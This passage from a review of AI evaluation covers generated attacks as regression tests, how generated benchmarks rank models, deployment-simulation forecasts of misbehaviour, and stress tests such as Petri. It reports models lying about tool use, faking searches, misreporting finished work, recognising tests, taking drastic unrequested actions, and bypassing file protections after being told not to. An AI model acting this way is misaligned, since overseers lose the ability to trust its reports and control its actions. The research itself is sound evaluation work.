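But this compares one run of the search with a crowd, which in some scenarios may have included hundreds of people. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. Nasr and colleagues expect that running the search several times would help considerably. The search did much better against individuals than against the crowd. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded in 75%, while the other two did worse than the search. Even this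 comparison isn't equal, since people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

### Generators as cheap regression tests

Generated attacks can be a useful test even if they don't find every weakness. Developers can rerun them after each change to a model, as software developers rerun regression tests to check that a change to a program hasn't broken anything. If a new version of the model fails on valid attacks that the old version withstood, its developers have found a real problem.

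Generators are well suited to screening model versions because they are fast. At the speeds Xiao and colleagues reported, a trained AdvGAN could produce attacks on 10,000 images for each of 100 model versions in under ten seconds in total, while optimising each image separately would take more than 3,000 hours. Developers could run the generator on every version and save slow attacks and human red-teaming for the versions that pass.

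The test can also be sensitive to small changes. Suppose the old version fails on 30 of 3,000 independent attacks and the new version fails on 60. If the two versions were equally robust, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests. This comparison can reveal a problem even if the 3,000 attacks don't represent all possible attacks.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, and weaker still if developers train the model on the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn that defences should not treat automated attacks as a target. Developers should therefore keep the test attacks out of training and occasionally retrain the generator against newer versions of the model. Training the generator against several models also helps, since GPT-Red often converged on a narrow class of attacks when trained against only one.

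A sudden improvement in measured robustness may only mean that a change to the model has masked the gradients the generator learns from. Developers can check this with an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as the one in AutoAttack.

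## Do generated benchmarks rank models as human-written ones do?

Generated benchmarks usually rank models in roughly the same order as human-written ones when the models differ widely in ability, but the order can change a lot when the models are close. Most of the evidence comes from general question answering, and the few results on robustness are mixed.

### How wrong scores can give the right order

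A test can misstate every model's score and still rank the models correctly. Suppose model C scores 70% on human-written questions and model D scores 60%. If the generated questions are easier and both models gain 20 points, C still leads by 90% to 80%. D overtakes C only if it gains over 10 points more than C does. If h is a model's score on the human-written test and g is its gain on the generated one, C stays ahead when

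$$g_D - g_C < h_C - h_D$$

In the opening example, the generated attacks understated model A's failure rate by 15 points but left model B's unchanged, which reversed the 10-point gap between them.

Researchers usually measure agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. For n models without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

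The scores below come from *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), which used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests. One was CondaQA, which tests whether a model understands what a passage negates.

| Model | Human-written questions | Rank | Generated questions | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 1 | 81.4% | 3 | 4 |
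| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 2 | 79.7% | 4 | 4 |
| o3-mini | 72.4% | 3 | 83.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7% | 4 | 76.3% | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 5 | 84.1% | 1 | 16 |

The squared rank differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 26)/(5 × 24) = −0.3. GPT-4o went from last place to first.

The other test was DROP, whose questions require counting, comparing or calculating with numbers in a passage. The five models scored 17 to 24 F1 points higher on the generated version, but they ranked in the same order (ρ = 1).

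Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so the perfect agreement on DROP is unlikely to be chance. The disagreement on CondaQA could be chance, because the generated set had only about 59 questions. With that few questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about ten points, and the best and worst models were only eight points apart.

### What GPT-4 Turbo's questions lacked

GPT-4 Turbo did badly with instructions based on those for the original crowdworkers, so Gill and colleagues wrote prompts that split the task into steps. The model wrote eight questions for each passage and checked them against the guidelines in further calls, and the researchers kept the first question that passed. One researcher then read a sample of each generated set and judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid.

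Both tests also include edits, which are small changes to a passage or question. Sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students compared generated edits and questions with human-written ones and chose whichever followed the guidelines better. Going by the paper's percentages, both the annotator and one of the researchers considered the generated edit valid in 83 comparisons. Annotators preferred the generated edit in 34 of these and the human one in 11, and the rest were ties. This count favours the generated edits because it excludes invalid generated edits but includes invalid human ones. Across all the DROP edits, annotators preferred the human version in 34% of comparisons and the generated version in 19%.

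All five models scored higher on the generated questions, which were easier than the human-written ones. Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain much of the difference between the tests. Before testing any models, Gill and colleagues removed the invalid items, had three people answer each remaining question, and kept only those on which at least two agreed. They suggest that the generated questions follow regular patterns and lack the creativity of human ones. On CondaQA, the generated questions averaged 18 words, compared with 27 for the human-written ones.

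GPT-4 Turbo is old, and a current model might write harder questions. But it would have to do more than follow the guidelines better, because even the valid generated items were easier than the human-written ones.

### Results on robustness

The edits in CondaQA and DROP test robustness directly. In one CondaQA passage, nearly all of a man's possessions were destroyed except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, the guitar was destroyed too. A model that follows the negation should change its answer about whether he could still play the guitar. Researchers measure this by grouping a question with several versions of its passage and giving credit only if the model answers correctly for every version.

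By this measure, Llama 3.3 came first on the human-written version of CondaQA, with 51.2%, and last on the generated version, with 36.4%. The rank correlation between the two versions across the five models was −0.36. For DROP, which pairs a question with an edited one that needs an extra step of reasoning, the correlation was 0.82. The generated sets had only 44 groups for CondaQA and 50 pairs for DROP, so neither correlation is precise. Still, a developer choosing the most robust model on the generated CondaQA would have rejected the one that did best on the human-written version.

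A generator can also reword existing questions without changing their answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that generated paraphrases largely preserved the ranking of models, and concluded that scores on the original wording may overstate what models can do. Rewording is easier than writing a new test because the human-written question already fixes the content and the answer.

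### General tests with closer agreement

*YourBench* (2025) presents a program that turns documents into test questions. From a few Wikipedia pages per subject, the program recreated seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, for less than $2 per subject. Eight models ranked by average score came out in exactly the same order on the generated questions as on the originals. Some luck was involved, because two pairs of models were less than half a point apart on the generated questions.

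The rank correlation was only about 0.30 across all 56 combinations of subject and model, but the published scores give rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.93 within each subject (astronomy, social science, virology and world religions). The pooled figure is low because the generator changed how hard the subjects were relative to one another. For example, Qwen2.5 72B scored 91% on the original social science questions and 52% on the generated ones, but its virology score rose from 56% to 65%. These shifts lower the pooled correlation even though they affect most of the models in a similar way.

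In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) took passages from twelve datasets that already had human-written questions and had models write new ones. Thirteen models then answered both sets of questions without seeing the passages. When the generated set mixed multiple-choice questions from five generators, the models' average scores on the generated and human-written questions had a rank correlation of 0.907. Across individual model-dataset pairs, the Pearson correlation was 0.743. For questions without answer choices, the rank correlation was 0.61.

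The rank correlation depended heavily on which model generated the questions. When a single generator wrote multiple-choice questions, the correlation ranged from 0.25 with a small Llama model as the generator to 0.92 with Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such easy questions that every model scored near 100%. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that its long, detailed questions helped the models too much.

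Llama 4 Maverick had reworded most of the human-written questions in this comparison to make sense without the passage and had added wrong answer choices, which may have increased the agreement. This might also help explain why Maverick's own questions agreed best with them, although rewording by two other models gave nearly the same results. In a separate test, model scores on questions generated from textbooks had a rank correlation of 0.83 with scores on six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

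Rankings were less stable in a study of systems that search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model to write the answer. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested such systems on four datasets, each with about 100 human-written and 100 generated questions. They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

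The researchers first varied how many passages the search returned and how strictly it filtered them, while keeping the same language model. The same one of the four settings usually came out best on both the human-written and the generated questions, with an average correlation of 0.84 on one measure of answer quality and 0.67 on two others. A correlation of 0.67 here means that the two sets of questions ranked one of the six pairs of settings differently. When the researchers instead kept the search fixed and compared up to five language models, agreement was often poor, and on some measures the rankings were partly reversed. They tested too few systems to check whether any of these results were statistically significant.

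*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) generated whole documents instead of questions. Twenty-five models wrote its 62,899 documents to match given library subjects and other specifications. The test was to sort the documents into 21 subjects. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a simple classifier can use, and compared the results with rankings on two collections of real material. The rank correlation was 0.870 with passages from old books and 0.765 with library catalogue records. The rankings on the two real collections correlated more closely with each other, at 0.958, but the difference could be due to chance.

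The scores themselves did not carry over. A word-counting classifier scored 0.88 out of 1 when trained and tested on the generated documents, but no more than 0.56 when trained and tested on either real collection. One reason is that the generated documents named their subject about three times as often as the book passages did. When Bommarito deleted words that gave away the label, the average score on the generated documents fell by 3.4 points, but the ranking barely changed (ρ = 0.987). The giveaway words made the test easier for nearly every model, so they had little effect on the order.

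None of these four studies tests robustness. Three concern general question answering, and Bommarito's concerns sorting documents.

### Why the results differ

How far apart the models' scores are probably explains a lot of the disagreement. When some models gain more than others from the switch to generated questions, the ranking is more likely to change if their original scores were close. On the original astronomy questions in *YourBench*, scores ranged from 44% to 93%, whereas the five models that Gill and colleagues ranked on CondaQA were all within about 11 points of one another.

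The number of models also affects the correlation. With results for only nine small models, Bommarito found a rank correlation of 0.450 between two sorting tasks on the generated documents, compared with 0.815 for all 24 models. Some of the agreement in the larger group comes from obviously weak models. Without the three weakest, agreement with the catalogue records fell from 0.765 to 0.655. Someone choosing among the best few models should therefore expect less agreement than the published correlation.

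Averaging also helps. If each model's gain varies independently from subject to subject, averaging over seven subjects shrinks that variation by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. This benefits YourBench and Majurski and Matuszek's twelve-dataset average, but not the CondaQA result, which comes from a single short test. Averaging can't remove an advantage that a model has in every subject, such as familiarity with the generator's style.

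A generated benchmark can use the same source documents as a human-written one and still rank models differently. Gill and colleagues reused CondaQA's documents and found a correlation of −0.3 between the generated and human-written versions, while Majurski and Matuszek also reused source documents and found 0.907. The kind of question may matter more than the source. Majurski and Matuszek's models had to answer without seeing the passage, so models that knew more facts had an advantage whoever wrote the question. CondaQA supplies the passage and tests careful reading, which depends more on the exact wording.

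The questions' difficulty also has to suit the models. If nearly every model scores close to 100%, as with GPT-4.1 mini's questions, a few answers determine their ranking. Majurski and Matuszek warn that their method isn't yet suitable for evaluating the most capable models.

Systems that respond to wording in the same way are easier to rank. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest this as one reason their search settings, which all used the same language model, kept their order better than different language models did. By the same reasoning, a generated test should be more reliable for comparing two versions of one model than for comparing models from different companies, unless one version has trained on the generator's output.

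### Models that answer their own questions

A model may do unusually well on questions it wrote, because they cover facts it has already learned or use phrasing typical of its own output. For this reason, Gill and colleagues tested models from several developers, citing Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), who found that models' scores can be inflated on tasks they generated.

A high score on its own questions doesn't prove that a model has this advantage, since it may be a better model or may write easy questions. To separate these explanations, researchers can have two models each write a test and then give both tests to both models. Let s(X, Y) be model X's score on model Y's questions. The combined advantage is

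$$\big[s(C,C) - s(D,C)\big] - \big[s(C,D) - s(D,D)\big]$$

Suppose C scores 90% on its own questions and 80% on D's, while D scores 84% on C's questions and 82% on its own. C leads by 6 points on its own test and trails by 2 on D's, so the combined advantage is 6 − (−2) = 8 points, or an average of 4 points per model. The answer keys must be correct, because otherwise a model can also gain by repeating its own mistakes.

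None of the studies here ran this full test, and their evidence of an advantage for the generator's own model family is weak. Gill and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write their questions. On CondaQA, the three OpenAI models scored an average of 9.3 points higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, compared with 3.0 points higher for Llama and Qwen. But GPT-4 Turbo itself gained only 3.0 points, and on DROP the two groups' gains were about the same, at 20.7 and 21.0 points.

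Bommarito looked for a similar effect by having four language models sort the generated documents by subject. The models had no consistent advantage on documents written by models from their own family. Their accuracy on these ranged from 5.3 points lower than on other documents to 2.7 points higher. This comparison doesn't adjust for how easy each family's documents were, and recognising a document's subject is a different task from answering a question. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that their generated questions favoured GPT-4o, which wrote them, but did not test this.

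Mixing questions written by models from several developers, as Majurski and Matuszek did, limits the advantage of any one model. A stricter method is to compare two models only on questions that were not written by either of them or by a closely related model.

### Questions chosen to defeat one model

The opposite bias arises when researchers make a test harder by keeping only the questions that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose three models each answer 80% of a large pool of questions correctly, and the researchers keep only those the first model fails. The first model then scores zero. The second, a close relative of the first, scores 50%. The third makes unrelated mistakes and still scores 80%. The selected test ranks the models far apart even though they are equally accurate on the full pool.

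If the attacks come from a generator trained against one of the models or a closely related model, the comparison is unfair in the same way as it was with the gradient attacks on the two digit classifiers.

Question selection can also affect how human-written and generated tests compare. DROP's question writers had to write questions that BiDAF, an early question-answering model, could not answer. Gill and colleagues did not impose this condition on GPT-4 Turbo, which may be one reason its questions were easier. The condition probably didn't favour any of the five models they tested over the others, because BiDAF is so different from all of them.

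Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share with wrong answer keys, just as bad labels make up a large share of a good classifier's apparent failures. If 5% of the keys on a two-answer test are wrong, and the model used for selection answers 80% of questions correctly both where the key is right and where it is wrong, about 17% of the questions researchers keep will have wrong keys.

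Researchers can reduce the unfairness by selecting questions that several unrelated models fail, and by leaving those models and closely related ones out of the final ranking. They can also test every model on a random sample of the original pool. If the models rank differently on the sample than on the selected questions, the selection may be the cause.

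## Do generated tests predict how a model behaves in use?

Generated tests can find failures that would matter in use and may rank models sensibly, but they are poor at predicting how often a failure will occur. OpenAI has tried to forecast these rates by replaying real conversations through an unreleased model. The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right, but on a test OpenAI had registered in advance, they were no more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

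### Stress tests and forecasts

A stress test shows which failures are possible by putting a model in situations chosen to make it fail. A forecast estimates how often each failure will occur in ordinary use. A stress test can expose a dangerous failure that would otherwise appear only after millions of conversations, but the failure rate it measures depends on which situations the designers chose.

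In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that generates stress tests. A researcher writes a short seed instruction, such as one that gives the tested model a chance to prevent its own shutdown. A language model called the auditor then plays the user and invents the setting, including the results of any tools the tested model calls. Another model, the judge, scores the conversation for behaviours such as deception. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

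Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version of Petri with 181 seed instructions and says its scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The absolute scores depend on how many of the instructions could elicit a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that researchers have nevertheless used Petri to try to measure how often behaviours occur, and warns that an automated auditor's results can depend on the material it receives.

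### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A forecast needs inputs that resemble ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take them from OpenAI's own records. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, keeping the conversation that led up to each message.
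2. Delete everything after that message and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another language model, the grader, label each reply for every tracked behaviour. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast for it.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

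The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

The users' messages are real, so no generator has to imitate them. But the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, and users might have written something different to the new one. The grader can also make the same mistakes before and after release, so a forecast can match the grader's later results and still be wrong about the true rate of misbehaviour.

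### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
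| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of deliberately difficult prompts that covers nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three successive releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%).

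Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were ties, which the researchers counted as wrong. The prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models, so they gave no prediction about it. Without the ties, deployment simulation got nine out of ten right and the difficult prompts got seven. Across all 27 changes, large and small, deployment simulation got 20 right and the difficult prompts got 16.

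OpenAI selected the difficult prompts from real conversations in which its models had misbehaved. Because the prompts weren't generated, the comparison shows the effect of skewed selection and doesn't measure how well generated prompts would have predicted behavior in use. A test with the wrong mix of inputs can show a change in the wrong direction even if every input is real. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use.

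Deployment simulation did less well against the simple assumption that nothing would change. The researchers had registered this comparison before they looked at GPT-5.4's real rates. For each behaviour, they scored the predicted rate p with

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big]$$

where N is the number of real replies they checked and K is the number that showed the behaviour. A lower score is better. Deployment simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few behaviours. The accurate forecast for lying about tools helped deployment simulation a great deal, while fabricated facts and calculator hacking hurt it by more.

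Deployment simulation was most useful for the behaviours whose rates changed the most. It predicted the new rate more accurately than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across three releases. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it looks, because common misbehaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

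Deployment simulation had a better average score than the difficult prompts for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. They had also revised their own forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at its real rates. The difference was not significant with the forecasts they made before release (p = 0.13).

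### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have given a figure only about three times too low.

To trace such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Let r(X) be the real rate for new model X, and r(X→Y) the rate when X continues conversations with old model Y. Then

$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)} = \frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)} \times \frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}$$

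The ratio r(X→Y)/r(X→X) measures the effect of using old conversations, and r(X→X)/r(X) measures the effect of differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that work differently. The two effects can partly cancel.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the separate software they used to produce replies. They say they have since fixed it, but only new forecasts can show how much that helps.

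Replaying conversations can also reveal new misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found it. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the skew, as with reweighting generated attacks. But old conversations may never trigger failures that depend on a model's new abilities, so developers still need stress tests.

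### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether stated or detectable. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will overstate its safety. A model might also behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. Nine models classified 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline. On a newer collection of transcripts, *EvalDetectBench* found AUCs between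 0.76 and 0.89 for 12 models, and the newest model from each of three large developers scored highest among that developer's models.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to detect evaluations. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of production conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate.

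The detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Some of the tests were mathematics competitions and coding exercises, and a model that recognises a competition problem may still answer it normally. The simulation was also an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast another model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that how much a real transcript looked like a test depended on which model wrote it, and that regenerating up to nine of the final messages did not remove this effect.

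Models' outputs sometimes mention that a prompt may be a test. GPT-5.2's reasoning did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test runs, depending on the type of test, but in only 0.018% of production conversations. A model that doesn't mention a test may still be aware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models distinguished test prompts from real ones, yet more than 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer compares stated awareness on its safety tests with the level on real prompts, gives the same warning.

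It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. That difference may arise because some scenarios are both easier to recognise as tests and easier to handle safely, and *SayDo* reports no systematic effect of awareness on outcomes. The effect can also go the other way. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when harmful requests were framed as hypothetical.

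### When a generator plays the tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and calls other programs, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 write the results that the tools would have returned. This tool simulator is itself a learned generator inside an otherwise real session.

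A test of the simulator used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge built on GPT-5.4 received the real ending of a session and a simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra context, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

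A judge that could not tell the endings apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time, but so would a judge that always picked the second one. In *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, Menon and Aranguri (2026) found a bias toward the second transcript in two Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 30 to 43 percentage points more likely to call a generated transcript realistic when it came second, and Claude Opus 4.5 was 7 to 9 points more likely. When the models scored transcripts one at a time, they rated every generated transcript below every real one, yet in pairs Sonnet picked the generated one up to 45% of the time.

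OpenAI's judge could clearly detect a poor simulation, since it was right 88.4% of the time when the simulator had no extra context. But its 49.5% accuracy on the improved simulations doesn't prove that they were indistinguishable from real sessions, because the researchers had spent eight rounds tuning the simulator's and the judge's instructions against each other. A different judge might notice other flaws.

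A more direct check compares misbehaviour rates in simulation with those in real use. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates were similar. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder, because the model may depart from the original session and make tool calls that have no recorded results.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could be used instead. They sampled about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the graded results with production rates for 19 behaviours.

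Forecasts based on WildChat were rough but useful. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent production data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although they predate that model by more than a year.

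The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the rest. A few extreme misses probably inflate that figure, since the average error was only 3.6-fold across eight kinds of misalignment that include all six. Weak results on these behaviours are unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll also checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, so WildChat could be an even worse guide to coding agents.

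### Why WildChat and Petri rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers by having them reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asking GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published set of Petri results. The two rankings of these eleven models had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of 55 pairs, differing only in where one model stood relative to two others.

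This is surprising because Petri invents long, high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat contains mostly short and ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is correct:

- Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations.
- Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. In that case, the agreement says little about rare, serious failures.

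Newer models generally did better on both measures, so the models' ages alone would produce some agreement. As with question benchmarks, rankings agree more easily when the models differ widely. Sheahan and Carroll also had to use release dates to infer some model names in the Petri results.

Sheahan and Carroll warn that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, which follow policies similar to its own. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking of the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. The close match with Petri makes a very large bias less likely, unless the Petri scores were biased in the same way.

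### Making Petri's scenarios more realistic

Researchers have made Petri's scenarios harder to recognise as tests, but most are still easy to tell from real use. For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. These changes cut stated evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some no longer noticed the better-hidden opportunities to misbehave, so a lower failure rate on a more realistic test doesn't always mean the model behaved better.

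Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work from. In scenarios that tempt a model to cheat on coding tasks, this raised how often a judge picked the generated transcript over a real one as more realistic (the realism win rate) from 4.6% to 32.8%. How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated did not change significantly.

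The same materials helped little in a scenario about shutting the model down. The win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, and then reached only 19.3%. Some situations look like tests no matter how good the details are. The judge even tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and chose the most realistic one. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The conversations also drifted further from the seed instructions, especially with GPT-5.5.

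Greater realism changed which failures appeared. In the original scenarios, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was mostly drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It stopped doing this in the realistic versions, and its overall score for concerning behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose, because it went along with harmful requests when they were hidden in routine work, though it had refused them when they were stated bluntly. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero.

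In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them towards a chosen situation, such as a file that the model lacks permission to edit. The continued sessions had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for Petri scenarios built from scratch. The comparison used only ten real sessions, and the judge saw the real opening along with the generated ending, which made the whole transcript look more realistic.

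In these scenarios, Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, kept getting around file protections after being explicitly told not to, while two other models stopped. This matches Moonshot's own earlier report that K3 was excessively proactive. But the scenarios don't show how often such behaviour occurs in use. The behaviour under test appeared in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model and the scenario, and the choice of scenario affected the rate more than the choice of model did.
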